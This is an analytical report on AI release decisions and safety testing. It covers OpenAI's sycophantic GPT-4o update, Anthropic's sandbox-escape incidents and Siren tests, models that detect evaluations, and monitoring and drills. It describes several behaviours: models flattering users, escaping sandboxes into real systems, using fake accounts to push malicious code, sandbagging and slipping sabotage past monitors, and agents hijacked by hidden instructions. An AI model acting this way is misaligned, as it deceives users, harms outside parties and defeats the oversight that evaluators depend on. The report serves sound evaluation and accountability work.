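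A failed safety evaluation would have blocked the launch, but a doubt about the model's personality would not, so the testers had to persuade others to act on their doubts despite good metrics. Like the inspectors who warned about Manchester's overloaded police officer, they seem to have been able to report a weakness but not to make anyone correct it.

OpenAI also appears to have made no one responsible for checking for sycophancy before release, as neither of its accounts names a person or team with that job. It had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, and employees said that work on sycophancy tests was under way, but none of this was part of the company's checks before release.

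One reason was that OpenAI's safety tests concentrated on people who might use a model to hurt others, but a sycophantic model can harm someone who has no bad intentions and is pleased with the answer. OpenAI added that it had only recently seen many people use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and that this had not been a main focus of its safety work. This partly explains the gap, but the company had already written the rule against sycophancy.

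### How user approval can reward flattery

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and the training system scores each one using reward signals for qualities such as accuracy, safety and how much users like it. The system then adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The result depends on how much weight each signal gets.

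Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user asks about a poor business plan. The main reward signal scores an honest answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while a signal based on users' ratings scores the honest answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.8. If the main signal has 90 per cent of the weight, the honest answer scores higher overall, at 0.67 to 0.53. If its share falls to 60 per cent, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.62 to 0.58. Repeated over many prompts, the second weighting trains the model to flatter without anyone instructing it to.

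Something similar happened to HH, according to OpenAI. The company had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, so testing them one at a time would not have exposed the problem. OpenAI also suspected that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

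The company called this an early assessment and has not published the data others would need to check it. There may have been other causes. Aidan McLaughlin, one of the company's model designers, wrote at the time that the update had launched with a system prompt that had unintended effects.

Researchers still disagree about how much sycophancy comes from training on people's preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tests models at different stages of training to find where sycophancy arises. In one test, the researchers contradict a model's answer, first with a bare objection and eventually with a citation, and count how often the model abandons a correct answer for a wrong one.

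### The difficulty of acting on a hunch

OpenAI has admitted that releasing HH was the wrong call, but the mistake was easier to make than it looks in hindsight. A change to a familiar chatbot will probably feel odd to people who know the old version well, and a company that held back every update that felt odd to testers would release very little. Neither account gives the number of earlier updates that testers had doubted and users then liked. Without that number, outsiders can't tell how much weight the doubts deserved.

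OpenAI described the choice as withholding the update or releasing it despite the testers' doubts. It could also have spent a few days measuring the problem they suspected. Testers could have written a hundred prompts containing bad plans and false beliefs, given them to HH and the version already in use, and counted how often each one agreed. The test would have been crude, but it would have given the decision-makers a number to consider alongside the A/B results. A short delay would have done little harm, since OpenAI expected the update to be so subtle that it had planned no announcement.

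### The restored version

When OpenAI withdrew HH, it returned the default chatbot to GG, an update from late March that was also sycophantic, though less so. Altman had complained about "the last couple of" updates, which included GG. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

The reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The cases do not establish that sycophancy caused the crises. HH was in full use for only a few days, so it cannot explain a pattern that lasted through the spring and summer.

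In August 2025 OpenAI made a new model, GPT-5, the default. It was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the nonprofit Common Sense Media compared it with GPT-4o that October. They found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, but it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Some users found it cold. Altman said ChatGPT could be more of a friend again, and OpenAI let customers choose its personality.

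### What OpenAI promised

In its two accounts, OpenAI promised to:

- treat problems of behaviour, such as deception, unreliability and personality, as launch-blocking, even if the evidence was only a tester's judgement and the A/B tests looked good;
- add tests of sycophancy to its checks before release;
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early;
- give long-term user satisfaction more weight in training;
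- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

The first promise matters most, because it would have given the testers the authority they lacked in April. But OpenAI did not say how strong an impression had to be to block a release, or who would decide.

Sanmi Koyejo, a researcher at Stanford, said in Goldman (2025), *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, that fully solving the problem would require substantial changes to how companies develop and train models. Georgetown Law noted that by the end of July, OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

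### What later releases show

The best public evidence about OpenAI's release decisions is in its system cards, which describe a model's safety tests. In October 2025 OpenAI introduced tests of mental health conversations and of emotional reliance on ChatGPT. It made both part of the safety review before release, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). These tests cover some of the worst consequences of sycophancy, but a model could pass them and still be sycophantic in other ways, such as praising a terrible business plan.

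A worse score has not automatically stopped a release. In November, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant, which did slightly worse on both tests than the version it replaced, though better than the August version. OpenAI said it would keep investigating, and in December it reported that GPT-5.2 had improved on both.

A clearer case came in August 2026, when OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports results from long simulated conversations that the company had made deliberately difficult. In those about self-harm, the share of acceptable replies fell from 96.7 per cent for the previous model to 90.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the new models. OpenAI called the drop statistically significant but released the model anyway, because bad replies had not increased in trials with real users.

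As in April 2025, a reassuring trial outweighed a worrying result. But this time OpenAI had checked for harmful replies in the trial, not just user satisfaction, and it disclosed the drop. The new model also did much better than those in use before June, which had scored about 85 per cent or less. However, OpenAI had warned in the GPT-5.1 addendum that such trials are small and bad replies are rare, which leaves wide margins of error, so finding no increase is fairly weak reassurance. The company gave no minimum score for these conversations, so outsiders cannot tell how bad a result would have to be to stop a release.

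The August card has no separate section on sycophancy, though OpenAI may run tests for it that it does not publish.

OpenAI has also found a more realistic way to test a model before release. Its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent conversations, removing the old model's last reply and having the new model write another. The study used about 1.3 million conversations and typically predicted the rate of a bad behaviour to within a factor of 1.5. The method cannot measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, but HH's flattery was common enough for users to notice within two days. OpenAI says the results have informed its release decisions, but does not mention sycophancy among the behaviours it measured. A simulation of one reply could also miss flattery that builds up over weeks.

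The company has made some behaviour tests a condition of launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model had to go through "blocking alignment evaluations" before most staff could use it as a coding agent. OpenAI introduced these evaluations because of the damage a model highly capable of hacking could do, so they do not show that a tester who finds a chatbot too flattering can now stop its release.

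The company still has a commercial reason to value flattery. In October 2025 Turley told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, and a memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. Such a goal is normal for a consumer product, but it gives weight to the same figures that helped get HH released.

### Outside tests

Independent researchers have continued to find sycophancy in OpenAI's models. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found agreement and flattery on average across 30 tasks. But it combined the results for GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, so the average cannot show how much the newer model had improved.

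*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) covers ChatGPT-5.3 and three competitors. In one test, the researchers described a quarrel to a model from each person's side in turn, to see whether it would tell both that they were right. They found that sycophancy differed between the ordinary chat window and the API, the connection that programmers use. This matters because researchers often test through the API, while most of the public uses the chat window.

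Such studies are hard to combine into a trend. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, a 2025 review, found that researchers define sycophancy differently and rarely ask people whether a model's answers seem sycophantic to them.

### Lawsuits and subpoenas

Plaintiffs have made more serious but unproven accusations. *OpenAIがGPT-4oの迎合性への社内警告を無視して早期公開し自殺や妄想を招いたとして7件の訴訟を起こされた*, an entry on the Japanese corporate-incident site 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, summarises seven lawsuits from November 2025 in which plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was studying the complaints. The allegation resembles what employees told the New York Times about HH, but it concerns the release of GPT-4o as a whole.

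The parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in April 2025, sued that August. Raine had begun talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March, before HH was released, so the case is about more than that faulty update. Digitalic's *Sycophancy* (2026) reported in July that the case was going to a jury.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, alleging that it had presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, point out that the states have the same lawyers and that long passages of the complaints are identical. The lawsuits should therefore not count as eight independent investigations that reached the same conclusion.

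On 12 June 2026, 42 attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for records on sycophancy and other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Those records could show who approved HH in April 2025 and what that person knew about the testers' doubts.

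## Anthropic's sandbox tests of 2026 and models that suspect a test

In April 2025 OpenAI had no test for the fault that its testers had partly noticed. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did have a test for one dangerous behaviour and compared several models on it. An older model misbehaved in 39 per cent of scenarios and the newest in about 3 per cent. Few of the organisations in the earlier cases had a retest with such a clear result. But compared with other recent Claude models, the newest also more often expressed suspicion that it was being tested, and a model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

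The test concerned sandboxes, which are closed computing environments that limit the files, tools and networks an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) can reach. Companies use them in everyday work to limit the damage from mistakes. Testers use them so that a model can attempt something dangerous, such as breaking into a computer, without harming anyone. In the summer of 2026, developers disclosed that some of their test sandboxes had not kept the models in.

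### Tests that reached real systems

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left an isolated test environment and reached the working systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. InfoQ (2026) named GPT-5.6 Sol as one of them. Anthropic responded by searching the transcripts of about 141,000 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. On 30 July, it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

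The search had missed a fourth incident, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Staff found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models independently. It was in a set of transcripts that the search had skipped, and the evidence had been in Anthropic's records for about seven months. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this turned up the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding the known cases again is some evidence that the wider search worked.

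The same outside partner built all four tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had given Claude access to the real internet.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, reported a different kind of case on 4 August. AISI had given Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on, as was its normal practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

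Anthropic paused its outside cybersecurity tests after the July incidents, according to Collab365's *Anthropic makes agent evaluations stop on sandbox escape*. It then introduced stronger sandboxes with no internet connection, explicit instructions about what a test covers, and a check of each sandbox before a run. Monitors can now block an action during a test, end the run and alert a person. These changes were published on 31 August, according to Kelly's *Anthropic Audited 141,006 Eval Runs*. AISI no longer turns on internet access by default.

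These are specific corrective actions, and Anthropic could take most of them without anyone else's agreement. It is too early to call them lessons learned. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports that an outside tester saw the model use a sandbox flaw to read files outside the sandbox. Anthropic rated the incident low severity. The card came out on 1 September, the day after the company published its changes, so the incident cannot be used to judge whether the new precautions work.

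OpenAI's follow-up to the Hugging Face incident is harder to trace. The company monitors its models during training and internal use as well as running fixed tests, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), but that account does not link the monitoring to the incident.

### What the weakened sandboxes measured

A stronger sandbox protects outsiders even if the model inside is careless about limits. Anthropic also wanted to know what a model would do if it found a gap in the sandbox. Its staff deliberately weakened sandboxes, gave the model a routine job and put something outside the sandbox that would help it finish.

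*Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures Anthropic has published from two tests of this kind. One test counted how often a model used outside material, such as files or credentials (passwords and access keys), in more than 1,800 scenarios. Mythos 5 did so in 39 per cent of scenarios, Sonnet 5.5 in 5.1 per cent, Opus 5.5 in 3.3 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, the newest of the four, on 9 November, together with Fable 5.2, which is the same model with stronger safeguards against misuse (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

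*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes the other test, Siren, which has more than 1,700 scenarios set in 26 kinds of weakened sandbox. The instructions never permit the model to leave the sandbox, but they may add pressure, such as a deadline or a warning about the consequences of failure. The models run without the safeguards that protect Anthropic's released products. A second, properly secured sandbox surrounds the weak one so that no real system is at risk, according to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026).

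Siren counts reaching outside the sandbox separately from misusing what is there. A model that looks beyond the sandbox but leaves the bait alone counts only as reaching. Anthropic calls it misaligned use if the model uses outside material in a way that no reasonable reading of the job would allow. Mythos 5 did this in 25.8 per cent of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7 per cent. The rate was between 0.6 and 1.6 per cent for Mythos 5.2 and the 5.5 versions of Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. These four models still reached outside in 21 to 32 per cent of scenarios, so the 3.1 per cent from the other test does not mean that Mythos 5.2 nearly always stays inside.

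Every model faces the same Siren scenarios, which makes the comparison much fairer than one between two fire drills in different parts of a ship. Scripting the scenarios this way is harmless, unlike the ordered surrenders in Millennium Challenge, because the model can still fail. The comparison's weakness is that Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 differ in many ways. According to 杨, Anthropic has not fully established why the newer models did better, but thinks that training examples and practice environments that teach models to respect limits may have helped.

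Anthropic also retested the same models after changing one thing at a time, which gives clearer evidence about causes. It added a description of the sandbox and six rules to the instructions, including a rule to stop and say so if the model needed something it did not have. This made every model 68 to 96 per cent less likely to reach outside the sandbox. Removing deadlines and warnings about cost changed the rate by at most 6 percentage points, while removing wording that gave the model broad authority over its machine or told it to search thoroughly cut the rate by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models.

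A third measure gave the model a tool for reporting a weakness, as an alternative to exploiting it or abandoning the job. With the rules, the reporting tool and a system that checks commands before they run, models reached outside the sandbox in at most 3.7 per cent of scenarios. Misaligned use fell to zero in five models and to 0.1 per cent in Mythos 5. Anthropic's fix therefore works in the test even for its worst performer, but customers have to use it.

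Faisal writes that every new Claude model must now pass Siren before release. O'Rahilly and Kaviani say, more loosely, that Anthropic runs the test before deployment to identify worrying behaviour and decide what to address. Regular retesting of that kind is valuable, but it does not require Anthropic to hold back a model that fails.

### Better behaviour or a better guess

The simplest explanation for the fall is that Anthropic successfully trained the newer models to respect limits. The pattern in Siren gives this some support, because the newest models often looked outside the sandbox but rarely misused what they found, as one would expect if they had learned what they were allowed to use. A model that recognized the test immediately and was trying to score well would presumably have stayed inside. However, a model might start looking outside without suspecting a test, then suspect one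 only when it finds an exposed password.

The other explanation is that the newer models recognise when they are being tested. Mythos 5.2 said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic said this made its behaviour in real use harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

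Anthropic also looked for suspicion that a model does not put into words. In its behavioural audit, a separate set of test conversations, an investigator used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scored each conversation from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the idea of being tested had shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached this score in 43 per cent of conversations, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's system card, the source of these figures.

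To interpret the 43 per cent, one would need to know how often the idea of a test also shapes the model's choices in real work. The further that rate fell below 43 per cent, the better the model would be at telling tests from real work.

Researchers can compare runs in which a model suspected a test with runs in which it did not. But if a future model suspected a test nearly every time, there would be too few runs without suspicion for a useful comparison.

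According to XenoSpectrum, AISI and Anthropic have disagreed about how much models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better because of training and how much because they were aware of being evaluated.

### The likeness to an announced drill

When a ship's crew knows that a fire drill will be held on Tuesday in a particular sleeping compartment, sailors can check the hoses and walk the route beforehand. Some of Bonhomme Richard's sailors rehearsed in the exact spot. Such a drill shows what they can do with warning, but their officers have to guess how they would handle an unannounced fire on a Sunday morning. Similarly, a weakened sandbox that a model recognises as a test can show that the model is able to keep to its limits, but not whether it would do so on an ordinary job.

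Recognizing the test does more harm in the AI case, though, because the sandbox tests measure inclination, while a fire drill mainly measures ability. Advance notice adds little to a crew's ability, so a warned crew that gets water onto the fire within 12 minutes has at least shown that it can. Any model capable of following a rule could follow it for the length of a test, so a perfect score from a model that knew about the test would be weak evidence of how it behaves at other times.

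Fire officers can keep the date of a drill secret, as the US Navy did with its unannounced inspections from September 2020. A model may work out that it is in a sandbox test even though nobody tells it. AISI describes an agent that inferred from its set-up and its knowledge of AISI's work that it was in a sandboxed evaluation. Testers can make their files and tools more realistic, but they cannot be sure which detail revealed the test.

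People who test AI models have some advantages over fire officers. They can put the same model through the same scenario hundreds of times, change one sentence and see what happens. They can also alter the model's internal activity, which fire officers can't do with the people they drill.

Suspecting a test could also be dangerous in real work. In the four incidents that Anthropic found, the instructions described a simulation, but the models entered real systems. A sailor who assumes that smoke is part of a drill may be slow to fetch a hose, and a model that suspects a test nearly everywhere may likewise take less care over real consequences. In its published principles for Claude, Anthropic allows the model to say that it suspects a test but advises it to act as if the consequences may be real.

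### Does suspicion change what models do?

Evaluation awareness grew quickly from 2025. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes work with OpenAI by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Some of the training meant to make OpenAI's o3 behave better at least doubled its awareness of tests. In a related model, awareness rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent between an early and a late stage of one training run. OpenAI later found that reasoning about being tested also increased in o3 and newer models during training meant only to improve ability.

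The overview *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced awareness of being tested in 10 to 15 per cent of behavioural audits, up from 1 to 3 per cent in earlier Claude models. Apollo saw so much of this awareness in early versions of Opus 4.6 that it doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend) without substantial further experiments. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could also tell when they were being evaluated.

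None of these figures shows that awareness improves a model's behaviour. To find out, Anthropic suppressed patterns of internal activity that accompany the thought of being tested while the model worked. Ivanov quotes the results from a system card, apparently the one for Opus 4.6. When one pattern was suppressed, the model mentioned tests less often and its behaviour became moderately more misaligned. It then behaved worse than unmodified Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, but better than Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing random patterns had much less effect, so the change was probably not caused just by disturbing the model. This is good evidence that awareness had moderately improved the model's test results.

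The same method could help distinguish between the two explanations for the sandbox results. If Mythos 5.2 still left outside material alone after researchers suppressed its suspicion, better training would be the more likely explanation.

A small experiment in November 2026 found a larger effect in Fable 5.2. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to the start of a task that offered an improper shortcut: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs without the line and 7 per cent with it. For Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. Fable 5.2 did cheat in a separate task from an established benchmark, which had accidental flaws rather than a planted trap.

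This is the most direct evidence that the newest model behaves better when it knows about a test, and Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2. But the evidence is thin. peralice did the work in a couple of days, called it very tentative, and tried the added line on only one task, having chosen the change that seemed most likely to have an effect. Fable 5.2 also cheated less than Fable 5.1 without the line, so recognising an explicit announcement cannot fully explain the improvement.

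*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a paper by OpenAI researchers, reports a contrasting result. It compared six models' decisions in tests with similar decisions in real use, when agents met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long job. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often voiced a wrong idea of what the test was for.

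Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them the evaluation's correct purpose or a false one changed the success rate substantially, in opposite directions. This may help explain peralice's result, because describing a benchmark as one that "measures agent behaviour" suggests its purpose as well as revealing that it is a test.

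A model's guess about the purpose of a test also complicates the comparison between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2. A model that thinks a sandbox test measures how well it finishes jobs might use the outside password to get a better score. Some of Mythos 5's 39 per cent could in principle come from this mistake, and some of the later fall could come from newer models guessing the purpose correctly. The six rules that Anthropic added to Siren may also have worked partly by revealing what the test was about. This matters less, since companies can give the model the same rules in real work.

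### Anthropic's own assessment

In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from a misaligned model from "very low" to "low", because the summer's incidents had made it less certain. It kept the estimate at "low" for Mythos 5.2 despite the far better sandbox results. Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentator's review of that model's system card.

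Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. According to 杨, Anthropic also warns that the Siren results are not estimates of how often such behaviour occurs in real use.

cheema's complaint is that the Mythos 5.2 system card measures how common awareness is but offers little or no estimate of what it does to behaviour. The complaint is fair. If the idea of a test shaped a choice in 43 per cent of audit conversations, readers need to know whether those choices were better or worse than the model would otherwise have made, and by how much.

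Watching models in real use is the closest thing AI developers have to an unannounced inspection. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found the model working around safeguards or permission checks in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the monitored responses. This low rate is reassuring, but it can't be compared with the model's 12.7 per cent in Siren, because an ordinary job seldom puts a useful password just outside a broken sandbox. The monitors may also miss some of this behaviour. Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic had tested at completing hidden side tasks undetected, which the company took as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor.

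Hsu and Arnesen's method addresses the first of these problems by comparing similar decisions in tests and in real work. They say they are starting to track the gap between the two directly, which would show whether a model that improves on the test also improves in real work.

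## What the cases share, where they differ and which remedies work

The table compares the eight cases. South Korea's laboratory drill has its own row because its participants acted much faster than the British officials who dealt with Cygnus. The time available is the period between the finding and the event that tested it, if there was one.

| Case | Finding | Owner | Time available | Action | Outcome |
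|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millennium Challenge 2002 | Blue's staff missed the preparations for an attack that sank 19 ships | Joint Forces Command for its planning concept; nobody evident for the fleet's exposure to missiles | No deadline | The command held back two concepts for more work | Unclear; no known retest |
| Japan's nuclear drills | The drills exposed little, but inspectors found that several off-site centres lacked filters | NISA, the regulator | Two years | None | Staff abandoned the centre near Fukushima Daiichi |
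| Winchester Accord | The Force Duty Officer had too many tasks | Greater Manchester Police | One year | A shared radio channel and a hotline, both after the bombing | The officer again had too much to do, and firefighters took over two hours to arrive |
| Exercise Cygnus | Britain's plans could not cope with a severe pandemic | A board of officials; one lesson belonged to "All" | Just over three years | Officials counted 8 of 22 lessons as complete in June 2020 | Covid-19 arrived before the plans for social care were ready |
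| South Korea's drill | Laboratories needed a quicker test for unfamiliar coronaviruses | The disease agency's own laboratories | Nearly five weeks | A pan-coronavirus test | The test detected the country's first case |
| USS Bonhomme Richard | The crew took too long to start fighting the fire in 14 drills in a row, by the Navy investigators' summary | The captain | Six months | No extra drills | The Navy lost the ship |
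| Arlington red-teaming | A reported 139 ways to make AI products misbehave, and vague risk categories | Each company for its product, NIST for the categories | Two years so far | Synthesia passed one missed video to its engineers | Unknown; the report is unpublished |
| GPT-4o update | Some testers thought the model slightly off | No named person or team | Days | OpenAI released the update, then withdrew it | Users had a flattering chatbot for several days |
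| Anthropic's sandbox tests | Mythos 5 used outside material in 39 per cent of scenarios | Anthropic | Months | Anthropic trained later models to respect limits and retested them | 3.1 per cent for Mythos 5.2, which may partly reflect suspicion of a test |

### Scripting

AI evaluations are more tightly scripted than any of the exercises. Every model gets the same questions or starts with the same files, and the testers decide beforehand what counts as failure. Scripting does no harm as long as the model can fail. The AI tests only weakly resemble Millennium Challenge, because none of the testers did anything like refloating a fleet and then ordering the enemy to surrender two islands.

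The resemblance to Japan's nuclear drills is much stronger. Japanese planners left out the accidents that would have defeated their plans. An AI developer can also leave a whole kind of failure out of its tests, as OpenAI did when it released the GPT-4o update without a test for sycophancy.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for its models' most dangerous abilities, guards against this in the areas it covers. Testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses, give it the best tools available, and treat the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Japan's planners did the opposite when they assumed that the containment vessel would hold. But the rules cover only three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. They define severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars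 in damage, so a chatbot that flatters people falls well outside their scope.

A fixed test can also become less useful with repetition, as a fire drill does when sailors always rehearse it in the same compartment. CAISI, NIST's centre for AI standards, helped analyse a competition in which more than 400 people tried to hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in the material the agents had to read. They made over 250,000 attempts on 13 models and hijacked each model at least once. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. A developer who tests a strong model only with old attacks collected from weak ones will therefore learn little about how well it resists hijacking.

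### Fear of embarrassment

The incident managers who spoke to Donahue and Tuohy feared that exercises would become more punitive if the Department of Homeland Security began using them to decide who received funding. AI companies may have even more to lose, because a bad result can drive customers away. They can also decline to join outside tests such as the one in Arlington.

There is less evidence that AI companies hide bad results from their own tests. OpenAI published some without any obvious commercial reason to do so. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September, admits that the model's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Astra had more control over what it wrote and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without the monitors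 noticing, and it sometimes got sabotage past them.

On current evidence, the cases are moderately similar, most clearly where someone outside a company controls the test of its products. The similarity may be stronger than it appears, because outsiders can't know what a company has left out.

### Missing owners

Under OpenAI's framework, a Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and makes recommendations. The chief executive, or a designee, decides whether to release the model and must provide the resources for safeguards. One person therefore has the duty, authority and money to act, which Louisiana's officials never combined for the buses. For the dangers OpenAI tracks, its arrangement has little in common with the cases that lacked an owner.

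A different weakness of this arrangement is that the person who decides is also responsible for the company's growth. The company's leaders appoint the advisory group and can act without it, although the board may reverse their decision.

Making someone responsible for a lesson is not enough to ensure that it is acted on. The captain of Bonhomme Richard could have ordered more drills, and the leaders of Greater Manchester Police could have put more staff in their own control room.

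The cases closely resemble each other when a correction has to pass from one organisation to another. Meta, for example, can't repair copies of Llama that others have downloaded.

### Ritual, and the drills OpenAI set aside

AI developers also have emergencies to rehearse, such as a model escaping its test environment at night. OpenAI (2023) included safety drills in the first version of its Preparedness Framework. It intended them to build "muscle memory" and to show how well the company's response would withstand pressures from its business and culture.

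The first version came close to promising a yearly drill. It said the Safety Advisory Group "will call for safety drills at a recommended minimum yearly basis", but the interval was a recommendation and the company's leaders had the final say on each drill.

The second version, dated 15 April 2025, lists among its changes that OpenAI would "deprioritize safety drills". The company said it was moving to a more durable approach of continuously red-teaming its safeguards and assessing how well they worked. That version still seems to be the current one. OpenAI does not appear to have published an account of any drill held under either version, though it may have held some privately.

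Red-teaming is a poor substitute for a drill because it shows whether a safeguard can stop an attack, but not whether the people on call will do their part. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that pages the safety, security and research teams when a monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The teams are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Because all three teams are paged, each might assume that another will act, as many of Bonhomme Richard's sailors did when the base's firefighters arrived. One unannounced drill could show whether this happens.

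At least one response has been slow. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an agent that reached the internet from a training sandbox. Nobody knows whether a drill would have shortened the delay. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a newer system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, but the people on call still have to make that decision.

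OpenAI's drills seem to have lapsed before they could become a ritual. They are more like the drill with outside firefighters that the Bonhomme Richard's fire safety council kept postponing, partly because it trusted other tests.

### Have required tests changed a release?

Evaluations could also become a ritual if a developer ran them only because its rules required it. For the first 16 months of OpenAI's framework, the results gave the company little reason to change course. The 2025 version reports that even the company's most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology and hacking. Such results don't make the tests a ritual, but they meant that nobody had seen how the company would respond to a bad one.

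This began to change in June 2025, when OpenAI outlined stronger safeguards, more testing and tighter security as its models approached the framework's "High" level in biology.

Astra was a harder case because the model was not known to have harmed anyone and had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, explains that a few days of evaluations had shown large advances in hacking. The night before publication, the company had concluded that it could not rule out the "Critical" level, at which a model can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Within a day, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

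OpenAI's other decisions that month are harder to credit to testing. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. It cited the Hugging Face incident as well as the evidence about Astra, so these decisions may partly be the kind of response most organisations make after a disaster, such as tightening security after a break-in.

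On 1 September, OpenAI officials told reporters that Astra needed additional safety measures before launch, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* (2026). OpenAI said only a group of testers would get the most advanced hacking abilities at first. It released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning. The test result changed the terms of the release and may have delayed it.

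OpenAI also had to write some of its rules late. The 2025 framework required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified matching safeguards, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, pointed out that OpenAI had still not specified its responses to Critical abilities. On 18 August 2026, after Astra had completed its first tests, OpenAI was still promising to revise the framework. The company could argue that the controls it announced on 7 August met the requirement, but a standard written after the result is easier to meet than one fixed beforehand.

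Other worrying results have not delayed a release. OpenAI released Astra although its reasoning had become harder to monitor. The company argued that the problem appeared mainly when testers told the model to hide, and that Astra broke security rules less often than its predecessor. In August it had released GPT-5.6 despite a worse score in conversations about self-harm. Tests of dangerous abilities therefore bear little resemblance to a ritual, because a bad result now has consequences. The resemblance is stronger for some tests of a chatbot's behaviour, where OpenAI has published no score that would stop a release.

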